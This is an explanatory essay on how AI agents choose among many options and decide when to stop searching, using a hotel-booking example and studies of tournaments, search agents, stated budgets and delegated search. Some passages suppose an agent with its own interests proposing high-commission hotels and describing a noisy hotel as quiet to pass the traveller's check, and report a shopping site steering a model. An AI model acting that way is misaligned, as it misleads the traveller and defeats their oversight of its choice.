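People seem to choose better when they pick from one group of options at a time, but it matters what happens to each group's winner. In *Reducing Choice Overload without Reducing Choices*, Besedeš, Deck and colleagues (2014) had 111 people choose among 16 lotteries. Each lottery paid $25 if the computer drew one of the cards assigned to it, so the best choice for everyone was the lottery most likely to pay.

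Everyone tried three formats. In the first, they saw all 16 lotteries together. In the second, they picked from four, then compared their favourite with three new ones, and repeated this until they had seen them all. In the third, a tournament, they picked one from each of four groups and then chose among the four winners.

| Format | Picked the best lottery | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 together | 23% | 89 seconds |
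| Running favourite | 25% | 124 seconds |
| Tournament | 36% | 142 seconds |

Carrying a favourite forward from round to round barely helped, although people saw only four lotteries at a time. Besedeš and colleagues found that people tended to stick with their previous pick. A previous pick with a 70% chance of paying was about as attractive as a new lottery with an 80% chance. In the tournament's last round, people had already picked all four lotteries once, so none had this advantage.

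People picked the best lottery in their group 48% of the time in each round of the tournament. If their errors had been independent, they would have found the best of all 16 only 23% of the time (0.48²). They found it 36% of the time, so someone who got one round right was probably more likely to get the other right.

The tournament's advantage looks smaller in money. People who chose from all 16 together gave up an average of 14 percentage points in their chance of winning a $25 prize, compared with 12 in the tournament, a difference worth about 50 cents. The tournament was the least popular format. Of the 30 people who did best with it, 73% said they preferred to see everything at once.

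A browsing agent can easily end up with a running favourite if it reads hotels page by page and remembers the best. It could plausibly become attached to that pick, as people do, since Lin and colleagues found that a good option late in a list often failed to displace an earlier one. The experiment doesn't show that models become attached in this way, though. An agent could avoid the risk by saving one hotel from each page and comparing them only at the end.

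### When more comparisons guarantee a better answer

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* that a knockout tournament can become as reliable as anyone wants, under certain conditions. In their method, a model writes *N* answers to a question. The software pairs the answers at random, has the model compare each pair *K* times, and keeps the answer that wins most of those comparisons.

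The proof needs two assumptions. The model must have some chance, *g*, of writing a correct answer. And whenever it compares a correct answer with an incorrect one, it must prefer the correct one with a probability of at least *p*, which is greater than one half. The chance that the knockout returns a wrong answer is then at most

(1 − *g*)^*N* + *R* × e^(−2*K*(*p* − 0.5)²)

where *R* is the number of rounds. The first part is the chance that none of the answers is correct, and it shrinks as the model writes more of them. The second part limits the chance that a correct answer loses along the way, and it shrinks as the model repeats each comparison. The whole process takes at most (*K* + 1) × *N* calls.

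A hotel agent can't create new hotels, but the second part of the formula still applies to a fixed list. Suppose exactly one of the 160 hotels is right, and the model prefers it to any other hotel 70% of the time. With eight rounds, the formula guarantees a failure rate below 5% if the agent compares each pair 64 times, which takes more than 10,000 calls. The formula is conservative, and just under 40 comparisons per pair would be enough, but that still means about 6,000 calls to choose one hotel.

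A knockout with a weak judge works much better when many of the options are acceptable. Suppose there are 128 hotels, each has a one-in-five chance of suiting the traveller, and the model picks the suitable hotel in 70% of the pairs that contain one of each kind. With one comparison per pair, the share of suitable hotels rises from 20% to 26% after the first round, then to 34%, and the final winner is suitable about 80% of the time. If the traveller wanted only the best hotel, and the model picked it in 70% of its pairs, that hotel would win all seven rounds only 8% of the time.

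The assumption about *p* is demanding because it must hold for every pair. If the model consistently prefers one wrong answer to the right one, repeating the comparison only makes the wrong result more certain. Chen and colleagues saw this limit accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. With a mixture of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 45% to 55% as the number of answers grew to 64, with little sign that it would reach 100%. On the questions that seemed to meet the assumptions, it rose from 55% to 80%.

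They also tested a league, in which each answer faces several opponents and the one with the highest share of wins is chosen. A correct answer can therefore lose to a particular rival and still finish first. On GPQA, the league did about as well as the knockout. With 16 answers, comparing each with four or five opponents was enough to match the accuracy of comparing every pair.

The knockout's gains were also more consistent across models for engineering than for philosophy. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model can spot a flaw when it sees two chains of reasoning side by side, but that comparing them doesn't help much if the model lacks the necessary knowledge. Similarly, an agent that repeatedly compares two hotels won't learn which is quieter if none of the reviews mentions noise.

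### Errors that come back in every round

Narrowing a list in stages can't correct an error that the model repeats in every round. If fake reviews always earn one hotel the highest score of all 160, it will win every round. Grouping, knockouts and a single pass would all pick the same winner if each hotel's score stayed the same throughout. Staging helps only with errors that depend on which other options are in the prompt, on their order, or on chance.

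An agent that narrows a list in rounds can still favor options that appear early. If it forms groups in the order of the booking site's list, the site's top hotel comes first in its group in round one and, as long as it keeps winning, in every later round. Shuffling the hotels before each round removes this advantage.

Using different models as judges can help with other biases. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a mixture of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 did better than either model alone once there were enough candidates, perhaps because each could correct some of the other's mistakes. But two models that read the same fake reviews may still both be misled.

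For the hotel search, gathering new evidence would probably help more than reassessing the old evidence. The agent could use code to filter the hotels by price and distance, then compare the remaining 27 or so in two groups using their review summaries. It could keep a few from each group in case this first comparison was wrong, then read the full reviews of those finalists and phone the best two or three.

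## Can a model be taught or told when to stop?

An agent that has narrowed 160 hotels to three finalists still has to decide when it has read enough reviews of each. Most research on this decision is about search agents, which answer questions by sending queries to a search engine and reading the results. Researchers have tried training these agents to stop at the right time, telling them how much of their budget is left, and writing a stopping rule into their instructions.

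### Searching too little and too much

A search agent can stop before it has the information it needs, or keep searching when it already has the answer. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, measured both errors in two small agents, R1-Searcher and Search-R1. For each search, they asked the model to answer the same sub-question without searching. It succeeded for 20.2% of R1-Searcher's searches and 27.7% of Search-R1's, so those searches were unnecessary. They also checked the steps in which the agents did not search, and found errors in 63% of R1-Searcher's and 34% of Search-R1's. These two figures probably overstate how often the agents searched too little, because a search would not have corrected every error in reasoning.

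Larger agents also keep searching after finding what they need. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six agents on 830 difficult questions. Human annotators had marked the documents that contain enough to work out each answer. After an agent found its first such document, 58% to 74% of its later searches turned up no new evidence. The other searches did turn up new evidence, so an agent that always stopped at the first such document would sometimes miss something useful.

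The agents that searched most were not the most accurate. GLM 5.1 answered 74.1% of the questions correctly with a median of 14 searches, while gpt-oss-120b answered 38.0% correctly with 33. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as runs that ended in a right one. But in 48% to 64% of the wrong runs, depending on the agent, the agent never found a decisive document. It had good reason to continue in those runs, but it needed better search terms. Stopping earlier would have saved time without making the answer right.

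Searching can also make an agent less likely to say that it has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search generally improved accuracy on questions with an answer, but made models worse at declining questions without one. The paper also found more unnecessary searching in reasoning models and deep research systems than in simpler ones. This could be a problem for the hotel agent if no hotel on the list is both quiet and under 150.

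On open-ended tasks, where the agent could always improve its work, stopping too soon seems to be common. In *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026), 65.6% of runs on one set of tasks ended because the agent stopped, after using a median of 32% of its budget. Agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not they had recently been improving. Across the two sets of tasks, the last submission was the best so far 26% and 30% of the time, compared with 47% and 44% for earlier submissions in the same runs.

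Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi (2025), in *Agentic Auto-Scheduling*, saw something similar when they had a model propose ways to make programs run faster. The model often stopped too early, after either a large gain or several failures, so their software could tell it to continue. A single attempt made the programs 2.66 times as fast on average, and the best of five attempts made them 3.54 times as fast, so one attempt often missed improvements that the same model could find.

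### Rewards and penalties for searching

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many questions and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent rewarded only for right answers learns to search too much. Within 50 training steps, the agent almost never answered without searching. The share of searches it made after it already had enough evidence eventually rose to about half.

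Subtracting a fixed penalty for each search did not solve this. The agent began skipping searches it needed, its accuracy fell, and training collapsed around step 250.

Tang and colleagues therefore made the penalty depend on the question. During training, the agent attempts each question several times with search and several times without. If it can reliably answer without searching, every search is penalized. If it succeeds only with search, the penalty applies only to searches beyond the fewest used in any successful attempt. Wrong answers get no search penalty, so the agent can't gain by guessing quickly. The penalties start only once accuracy has stopped improving.

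Across seven sets of questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way was right 48.7% of the time and made 0.97 searches per question. The most accurate rival method was right 49.8% of the time with 2.19 searches per question. Tang and colleagues' method therefore made less than half as many searches and was about one percentage point less accurate.

Wu and colleagues rewarded a model for right answers only when it was also confident in the search queries it wrote. This reduced the error rate in steps without a search from 42.0% to 34.7%, but unnecessary searches fell only from 21.1% to 19.9%.

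### When results stop being useful

Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, score how useful each search result is:

usefulness = *ρ* × novelty + (1 − *ρ*) × effectiveness

Novelty measures how much the result adds to what the agent has already read, and effectiveness measures how much it helps with the question. The number *ρ*, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. If usefulness stays below a threshold for several searches in a row, the software prompts the agent to stop. If the agent tries to stop while results are still useful and the agent's confidence in the right answer is low, the software prompts it to search once more.

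These messages appear only during training and gradually disappear, so the finished agent has to decide for itself. On seven sets of questions, its average accuracy was 9.4 points higher than Search-R1's with a 7-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points higher with a 3-billion-parameter one. But the larger model's gain over a stronger version of Search-R1 was under 5 points.

The method also teaches the agent to open only the useful parts of documents, so better stopping explains only some of the gain. Training the smaller model without the messages about stopping and continuing lowered its accuracy from 41.1% to 38.0%.

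To test whether the smaller agent had learned to stop at the right point, they then forced it to search once more or took away its last search. The table gives accuracy percentages on two of the sets.

| Questions | Stops when it chooses | One more search | Last search removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 53.3 | 51.8 | 40.1 |
| HotpotQA | 40.2 | 38.1 | 29.4 |

Stopping one search early did far more harm than stopping one search late. But the agent averaged only 1.6 searches on the first set and 2.4 on the second, so cutting one often removed most of what it had found. An agent that skipped one hotel out of 50 would lose much less.

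The default usefulness score depends on the known right answer, which makes it hard to use for choosing a hotel. Xiong and colleagues also tried a version based on how much each result changed the model's beliefs and reduced its uncertainty. This version still beat Search-R1.

### Learning from nearly identical cases

Another approach is to show a model pairs of cases that look almost the same but call for different decisions. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *CaRT* with simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. After each answer, their trained model decides whether to stop or ask another question. When it stops, a separate model makes the diagnosis.

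The training data came from conversations in which one question and answer raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points. The conversation up to and including that exchange was labelled "terminate". A second version, labelled "continue", replaced that last exchange with one that left the chance below 30%. Both versions are the same length, so the model can't tell them apart by counting questions. GPT-4o wrote a reason for each decision, and the model learned from both the reasons and the labels.

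A similar pair for the hotel agent might differ only in the last review the agent read. In one, a guest reports sleeping well in a room above the street, and in the other, the guest describes the breakfast. Only the first review gives the agent a reason to stop reading about noise.

The model trained on these pairs diagnosed more cases correctly than a rule that asked a fixed number of questions, when both asked the same number on average. An untrained model and one trained on ordinary examples did about as well as the fixed rule, but both did worse than the rule on skin conditions, which were not part of the training. The model trained on ordinary examples seemed to have learned only to stop when a conversation got long. In a second test, CaRT decided when a model had reasoned long enough about competition mathematics problems, and accuracy rose while the model wrote less.

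The evidence for including reasons is weaker than the evidence for using pairs. When Liu and colleagues asked models to classify original and altered conversations, the model trained on pairs alone was right 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the one also trained on reasons. They argue that reasons help the model generalise, based partly on a test of its internal representations. But that test used only about 30 conversations, and the difference it found could be due to chance.

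### Stopping when one answer is far enough ahead

A developer can also improve accuracy by asking a model the same question several times and taking the most frequent answer. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) shows when to stop asking.

The simplest case has two possible answers. The model gives its more common answer with probability *p* each time, and the developer knows *p* but not which answer is the common one. Each time one answer's lead grows by one, the odds that it is the common answer are multiplied by *p*/(1 − *p*). To be right with probability 1 − *δ*, the developer should stop when the lead reaches

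log((1 − *δ*)/*δ*) / log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

rounded up to a whole number. If *p* is 0.7 and the developer wants 95% confidence, one answer has to be ahead by four, which takes about nine attempts on average. A score of 4 to 0 is as convincing as 24 to 20. If *p* is 0.9, a lead of two is enough.

The exact calculation becomes very slow when there are many possible answers. Huang and colleagues proved that a simpler rule, which counts the two most frequent answers separately and groups the rest together, is just as efficient when the required confidence is very high. They tested it on everyday knowledge questions, using other questions to estimate how the model's answers are usually spread. At 99% confidence, three models needed 22% to 32% fewer attempts than with an older method that doesn't use this information, and accuracy changed by less than one point.

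But the rule identifies the model's most frequent answer, which may still be wrong. On these questions, that answer was correct 87.6% of the time.

For hotels, the agent would have to shuffle the list before each attempt, or the answers might agree only because the model tends to pick early options. The rule also requires the most attempts when two hotels are almost tied, even though a traveller would probably be happy with either. If the model picks one hotel 51% of the time and the other 49%, the agent needs a lead of 74 picks for 95% confidence, which takes more than 3,000 attempts on average. The agent therefore also needs a limit on the number of attempts.

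### Telling the agent its budget

A budget sets the latest point at which an agent can stop. The method in *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) keeps exploring until it reaches that limit, even after it has found a valid answer. If the budget is nearly gone and the method has no answer yet, it picks the most promising unfinished attempt and forces an answer. The user gets a result, but the agent uses the whole budget even on easy questions.

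*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling agents their budget helps them decide when to stop. The agents answered questions with a search tool and could take up to eight actions. In some runs, the researchers secretly replaced the search results with unrelated paragraphs for all or part of the search. An agent therefore had reason to try again after one bad result, but less after five.

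When asked, the agents correctly identified useless results 97% to 100% of the time, but they rarely acted on this. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one of 284, although it got 114 right when the software forced it to answer at that point.

The basic instructions didn't mention the limit of eight actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search may have been a reasonable response to them. When the instructions included both facts and a counter, the three smallest models answered more often, but mostly on their last action. With a limit of 16 actions, they waited until the sixteenth to answer, which roughly doubled their searches when the tool had failed, but didn't improve accuracy. Qwen3-32B usually stopped around the sixth action of eight, but it was no more likely to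 stop after a run of useless results than after a run that included a useful result.

### Writing the rule into the prompt

Developers also write stopping rules into an agent's instructions. OpenAI's 2025 prompting guide for GPT-5 suggested giving the model criteria for when to stop gathering context. Anthropic's 2025 account of its multi-agent research system described early agents that kept searching when they already had enough information, and recommended instructions that match effort to the question's difficulty.

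Zhang and colleagues gave agents the more precise rule of answering after five useless results in a row. In another version, they told agents the budget and a price for each search. They compared both versions with software that enforced the rule by removing every option except answering. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over six situations in which the search tool worked, failed or recovered.

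| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 19.2 | 26.3 | 44.8 | 50.9 |
| Budget stated | 32.8 | 31.2 | 46.4 | 58.1 |
| Budget and price stated | 32.6 | 31.7 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| Rule stated | 20.6 | 26.7 | 43.9 | 52.6 |
| Rule enforced | 23.7 | 32.8 | 47.4 | 57.2 |

Telling the models the stopping rule made little difference to their accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it some of the time, while the other two often answered early regardless of what they had found. Showing the three smallest models a running count of useless results did not make them stop based on that count either.

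A stated budget gave about the same accuracy as the enforced rule, and much higher accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, which otherwise tended to answer too early. The advantage of enforcement is that the stopping point depends on the results. When the limit doubled, agents under the enforced rule still stopped at the same action.

More capable models still had the problem. Without help, only Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop partly on the evidence, and it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. Giving Qwen3-32B time to reason made it stop too readily. When the search tool failed twice and then recovered, the model answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result.

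The threshold of five suits this test because the search tool either recovered within three failures or never recovered. A different tool might need a different number. The best action after stopping also depends on the task. An agent can sometimes answer a factual question from memory, but it can't know tonight's room prices that way. If a booking site keeps returning irrelevant hotels, the agent should try another site or tell the traveller.

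Some agents are slow to switch away from a failing search tool. Zhang and colleagues gave agents a main search that always failed and a backup that worked. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched to the backup after the first useless result, but Llama-3.1-8B had switched by its fourth action for only 17% of questions.

### From finding an answer to finding the best option

Finding good evidence for the answer to a factual question is a reason to stop searching, but finding an acceptable hotel doesn't show whether a better one is on the next page. Training an agent to stop once it has an answer could therefore make it more likely to book the first hotel that seems to fit, much like an agent with first-proposal bias.

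Each of the hardest shopping tasks in *CAVEAT* has 2,112 products on 88 pages, and exactly one product is best on everything the user asked for. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol bought that product in 90% of runs when the site did not try to steer it. When the site promoted other products, the model failed in all 50 runs, each time stopping on the first page and buying something that met the basic requirements.

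The researchers then gave the agent a fixed record of the user's request and a tool for checking its decision before it bought anything. The tool required the agent to justify ending its search using what it had seen, and to check whether any missing fact could change its choice. The agent bought the best product in 12 of 15 runs with both additions and in 10 of 15 with the checking tool alone. With similar advice written into its instructions, it did so in only 2 of 15, although the advice also made it take many more steps.

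The agent could ignore the tool, so enforcement isn't always necessary. Having to support a claim that the search is complete may work better than a general instruction to search widely. With the same additions, the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 6 of 12 runs on lodging tasks, up from 2. These samples are small, and weaker models may not be able to use the tool well. On easier shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded in only 4.2% of runs with the tool, and in 22.9% after training on examples of the procedure.

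Forcing an agent to look further doesn't always change its choice. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes software that rejected an agent's work when it looked finished and made the agent try more combinations. In one run, the agent tried more and still kept the original method. The extra search may still have been useful, since it gave the agent better grounds for its decision.

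*CAVEAT*'s tasks still have a best answer that software can check, which the search for a quiet hotel does not.

A run of disappointing results is also a weaker reason to stop when the agent is comparing hotels than when its search tool is broken. Suppose the agent reads listings in random order and stops if five in a row fail to beat its favourite. After it has read 20 hotels, there is an 80% chance that the next five will all fail. If they do, there is still an 84% chance that the best of the 160 hotels is among the 135 it hasn't read.

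Whether to continue depends on how much better that hotel is likely to be. If hotel values are spread evenly and the best is worth 100 more to the traveller than the worst, the best of 160 is worth about 3.2 more on average than the best of 25. Reading the other 135 listings would cost 2.70 at 2 cents each, but 270 if each took 2 worth of the traveller's time. The reservation value depends on the cost of reading each listing, while a fixed rule of stopping after five disappointing hotels ignores it.

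Researchers could adapt CaRT's method by simulating travellers with known preferences. They would label a search "continue" when the unread listings were likely to contain a hotel that was better by enough to justify the effort, and "terminate" otherwise. The labels would be only as accurate as the simulated preferences, and the trained agent would still have to find out how much a real traveller cares about quiet.

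## Which stopping rule fits what the user asked for?

Travellers rarely quantify how much they care about quiet, but an agent can find some clues in the wording and circumstances of a request. "Anything decent", "the cheapest that is quiet" and "the best for our anniversary" each require a different search of the same 160 listings.

### What each request implies about effort

Higher stakes justify a longer search, but by less than one might expect. If hotel values are spread evenly and the list doesn't run out, an agent that follows the reservation value opens on average

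√(*S* / 2*k*)

listings. Here *S* is how much more the best hotel is worth to the traveller than the worst, and *k* is the cost of one more look, in the same currency. If the stakes are 25 times as high, the agent should look at only five times as many hotels. The amounts in the table are invented.

| Request | *S* | *k* | Hotels examined, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anything decent", traveller waiting at the station | 20 | 1.00 | 3 |
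| "Anything decent", for next month | 20 | 0.02 | 22 |
| "The best for our anniversary", reading listings | 500 | 0.02 | 112 |
| "The best for our anniversary", phoning hotels | 500 | 2.00 | 11 |

The first two rows have the same wording and differ only in how much delay matters. A traveller standing outside with a suitcase has to wait through every extra minute of searching, while a longer search for next month's trip only uses a little more computing. In both cases the agent can satisfice with a low standard, but it still needs one, because a room with three recent complaints about bedbugs isn't decent even if that hotel replied first.

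A user who asks for "the cheapest that is quiet" has almost specified the stopping rule, which is to sort the hotels by price and take the first that passes the noise check. If one hotel in five is quiet, this takes five checks on average. Comparing all 160 hotels would not improve the choice, so the agent should put any spare effort into checking the noise more carefully.

The anniversary request has the highest stakes and is the vaguest. "Best" could mean a view, a good restaurant or the hotel where the couple stayed ten years ago, and reading more listings won't help an agent that ranks them by the wrong thing. Couples usually plan such a trip weeks ahead, so waiting a day for an answer does little harm unless rooms are running out. Staged filtering fits this request best, with the couple choosing among the finalists.

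The agent can search less before booking if the booking is easy to undo. Suppose a room costs 120 with no refund, or 128 with free cancellation. The refundable rate is cheaper on average if the traveller has more than about a 6% chance of cancelling. It also lets the agent hold a room and keep looking, but if the agent books another room and forgets to cancel the first, the traveller pays for both.

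A search can use other people's time and money as well as the traveller's. Hotel staff have to answer the eleven phone calls, and the company that runs the agent may pay for the computing. A company that pays for the computing has a reason to stop the search sooner than the traveller would want.

### Too literal or too free

An agent that takes "the cheapest that is quiet" literally could book a motel on an industrial estate, forty minutes from the station, for 61 a night. One that reads it too freely might book a prettier hotel for 95 because most people would like it better. OpenAI (2025) warns against both mistakes in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Models should consider an instruction's intent and context as well as its wording, but must not pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor imply. Anthropic's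 January 2026 constitution for Claude likewise asks the model to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally.

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow it. OpenAI has since revised the spec, most recently in August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the rules described here.

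For tasks such as booking a trip, OpenAI requires a "scope of autonomy", a shared understanding of which steps the model may take, how much time and money it may spend, and when it has to ask. In OpenAI's example, a user wants a business trip to London with a hotel near Canary Wharf and tells the model to book everything through a saved account. The model checks with the user once before it starts. It lists what it will book, assumes the user prefers non-stop flights, and proposes a limit of $4,000 and 24 hours.

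That agreement covers when the agent may spend money but gives little guidance on when it should stop looking. Its only standard for the hotel is the location, so an agent could take the first hotel in Canary Wharf or compare fifty and stay within the scope either way. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in fields such as maximum cost and latest time, with a free-text field for anything else. A limit such as "no more than one noise complaint" would have to go in the free-text field.

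Other rules apply more directly to the hotel search. A model may not exceed its scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest, but it should tell the user if a wider scope would substantially improve the result. The hotel agent should mention the excellent hotel at 151 but not book it. A model should also prefer steps that are easy to undo, which favours rooms with free cancellation.

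If the model can't find out what the user wants, OpenAI asks it to pick something acceptable in all the plausible cases. For example, if the agent doesn't know whether the traveller would mind a fifteen-minute walk, a fairly quiet hotel nine minutes away is a safer booking than a silent one fifteen minutes away.

OpenAI also wants models to avoid trivial questions and to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. People who have to confirm every small step may get used to approving everything. But assuming average preferences works poorly when travellers disagree, such as about whether quiet matters more than a short walk.

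### An agent with interests of its own

These rules assume the agent is trying to serve the user. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, worked out how well a principal can do when the agent has its own preferences and the principal can't watch the search.

In the main model, the agent examines *n* options, each drawn independently from the same population. Every option has one value for the principal and another for the agent. If the options are hotels, these values could be how well the hotel suits the traveller and how much commission it pays the agent. The agent proposes one option, and the principal accepts or rejects it without seeing the others. If the traveller accepts any proposal, the agent proposes the hotel with the highest commission, however unsuitable it is.

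Suppose the traveller instead announces a threshold in advance and will accept only hotels above it. The agent gets nothing if the traveller rejects its proposal, so it proposes the qualifying hotel that pays it the most. Kleinberg and Kleinberg proved that some threshold always gives the traveller, on average, at least half the value they would get by examining the same number of hotels in person and choosing the best. This holds however much their interests conflict, and the traveller doesn't have to know what the agent prefers.

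### Where the half comes from

The proof relies on a prophet inequality, which compares a chooser who sees offers one at a time with a prophet who foresees them all. The chooser has to accept or reject each offer immediately, as with the used cars, while the prophet takes the best one. In 1984, Samuel-Cahn showed that the chooser can average at least half as much as the prophet by setting one suitable threshold and taking the first offer that passes it.

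If the agent ranks its hotels by commission, highest first, and proposes the first one that passes the traveller's threshold, it picks the same hotel as a chooser who meets them in that order and uses the same threshold. Samuel-Cahn's result holds for any order, so it also holds when the hotels are ordered by commission.

To secure at least half of what someone choosing freely would get on average, the agent can set the threshold, *θ*, at a level that the best of the *n* hotels exceeds in half of all searches. The traveller then gets a hotel half the time, and it is always worth at least *θ*, which contributes *θ*/2 to the average. For any particular hotel, there is at least a 50% chance that none of the others qualifies, in which case the agent proposes that hotel if it qualifies, however much it is worth. On average, the traveller therefore also gets at least half of the expected value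 above *θ*, added up over all the hotels. Someone choosing freely can't average more than *θ* plus all of that value, which is at most twice what the traveller gets.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that no threshold can guarantee more without further assumptions. Suppose nearly all hotels are worth 1 to the traveller, and there is a 1% chance that the list also contains one worth 100, which the agent likes less than the others. A traveller choosing freely would get 1.99 on average. One who accepts ordinary hotels gets 1, because the agent will pick one of those. Insisting on the exceptional hotel also averages 1, because it is on the list in only 1% of searches.

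When hotels vary less in value, a threshold can do much better than half. The table applies the model to 160 hotels with values spread evenly from 0 to 1, where a free choice would average 0.994. The last two columns give the average value to the traveller, counting a search with no acceptable proposal as zero.

| Threshold | Chance that no hotel qualifies | Agent's preferences unrelated to the traveller's | Agent's preferences the exact opposite |
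|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | about 0% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.03% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 0.9957 (the one in the proof) | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a threshold of 0.95, even an agent trying to give the traveller the worst possible hotel must propose one worth 0.96 on average. The threshold in the proof is much too strict for this list because it also has to work for extreme cases.

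A traveller could avoid the zeros by relaxing the standard after a rejection, but an agent that expects this has less reason to meet the standard the first time.

### When looking costs something

The main model leaves out the cost of searching. Kleinberg and Kleinberg also studied an agent that pays to check options from a known list, each of which may turn out to be unavailable. A threshold still guarantees at least half of what the best possible search would bring after costs, but the principal has to apply it to each option's reservation value. As before, this is the option's value minus *c*/*p*, where *c* is the cost of checking the option and *p* is the chance that it is available.

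Suppose each phone call costs 0.04. One guesthouse would be worth 1 to the traveller but has only a 5% chance of a free room, so its reservation value is 0.2. Another would be worth 0.7 and has an 80% chance, so its reservation value is 0.65. If the traveller accepts only guesthouses with a reservation value of at least 0.5, they would refuse the first even if the agent found a room there. That seems perverse, but without this rule, an agent that earned a large commission from such guesthouses might spend its time calling them despite the low chance of a room.

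If the agent can check only a limited number of options, the guarantee falls to about 32%. Kleinberg and Kleinberg left open a case close to what a browsing agent does, in which the agent draws hotels from an unknown population, spends resources on each look and decides when to stop.

### When a booking site influences the agent

This model is useful even when an agent has no selfish motives. If hotels pay for their rank on a list and the agent tends to pick from the top, it in effect has a private preference for the hotels that pay.

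A threshold partly protects against this, but only for qualities that the traveller can check before accepting. They can check the price on the payment screen and the distance on a map, but they can't hear the street, so an agent that favours a noisy hotel could describe it as quiet and get it past the threshold. Independent evidence, such as a recent review that mentions sleeping well, would make the standard harder to evade.

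The guarantee is also relative only to the best hotel the agent examined. If a booking site shows the agent only ten mediocre hotels, the traveller can expect at least half the value of the best of those ten.

When the agent's gains are unrelated to the traveller's, a single threshold guarantees about 63% of the best option's value. If the traveller can also see the agent's commission, they can demand a better hotel when the commission is higher. With 160 hotels, this raises the guarantee to about 72%.

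OpenAI rules out one source of bias by barring its models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or other providers of language models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states the aim of optimizing responses for user benefit instead of revenue. But a business that builds its own agent on an OpenAI model can still narrow the options, because the Model Spec normally gives a developer's instructions priority over a user's. In one of its examples, a shop's assistant steers a customer who asks about a competitor's product back to the shop's own. A booking site could presumably limit its agent to partner hotels in the same way, and the traveller might never see that instruction.

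### How people choose for others

*Effects of Self–Other Decision Making on Regulatory Focus and Choice Overload* (Polman, 2012) reported six studies, including one in the field. People were less satisfied after picking from many options than from few when they chose for themselves, but more satisfied when they chose for others. Polman attributes this to people concentrating on avoiding a bad outcome when they choose for themselves and on achieving a good one when they choose for others.

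Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Polman's result. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, a 2024 review, repeats the finding for choices such as wine, ice cream and school courses, citing a single reference. In Dolk's student thesis, *Self-Generated Choice Overload*, people thought up their own options. They came up with more when choosing for someone else, but their satisfaction did not differ clearly. Scheibehenne and colleagues did not, on average, find even the first half of Polman's result, overload among people choosing for themselves.

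Polman's finding also concerns the satisfaction of the person who chooses, not the person who lives with the choice. A human assistant may enjoy picking from 160 hotels, but that doesn't mean the traveller will like the hotel more. Software has no such satisfaction to measure, so the finding is not a reason to give an agent a longer list.

Related studies suggest that people choosing for someone else can depart from that person's preferences in more than one direction. *Self–other decision making and loss aversion* (Polman, 2012) found in eight studies that people gave less weight to losses when choosing for others. But in *Justifying Decisions*, people choosing for others leaned more towards "impoverished" options, which have few strong points and few weak ones, because they felt more need to justify the choice. The first tendency could lead an assistant to gamble on an unusual guesthouse,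 and the second to book a bland chain hotel with little to complain about. Language models may have picked up both tendencies from text written by people, but these studies didn't test that.

### One hotel, a shortlist or the full comparison?

No published experiment seems to have given people the same agent and varied whether it returned one pick, a shortlist or the full comparison. Shoppers in the surveys were happier to let an agent compare products than buy them, which suggests that many people want to make the final decision themselves. The surveys don't show how many options people want to see.

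Experiments on other choices haven't found a consistent best number of options. In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, people offered 4 or 16 mental health exercises were more satisfied with their decision than people offered only one, and appeared more likely to do an exercise. In *Choosing from an Optimal Number of Options Makes Curry and Tea More Palatable*, people found a tea they had chosen tastier than one they had been given, but the difference was significant only when they chose from nine teas, not from three or twelve. This doesn't show that nine is the best number, because the study was small and an effect can be significant in one group but not in another even if the two groups barely differ.

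Getting a single exercise from an experimenter also differs from getting a single hotel from an agent you asked to search. These results, together with the average effect of roughly zero in the overload research, don't support any general number of options for a shortlist. The number should probably depend on how many real trade-offs remain. If one hotel is the cheapest, quietest and closest, the agent has no reason to add others. If quiet hotels are far away and close ones are noisy, it needs to include at least two to show the traveller what they would be giving up.

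Tests with simulated users could not reliably show which stopping rule fits a user's request. Sun and colleagues compared real shoppers with language models simulating them. The simulated shoppers often explored more varied products, gave lower satisfaction ratings and had a stronger preference for a shopping assistant over ordinary search. Such tests might therefore overestimate how much people want an agent to do for them.

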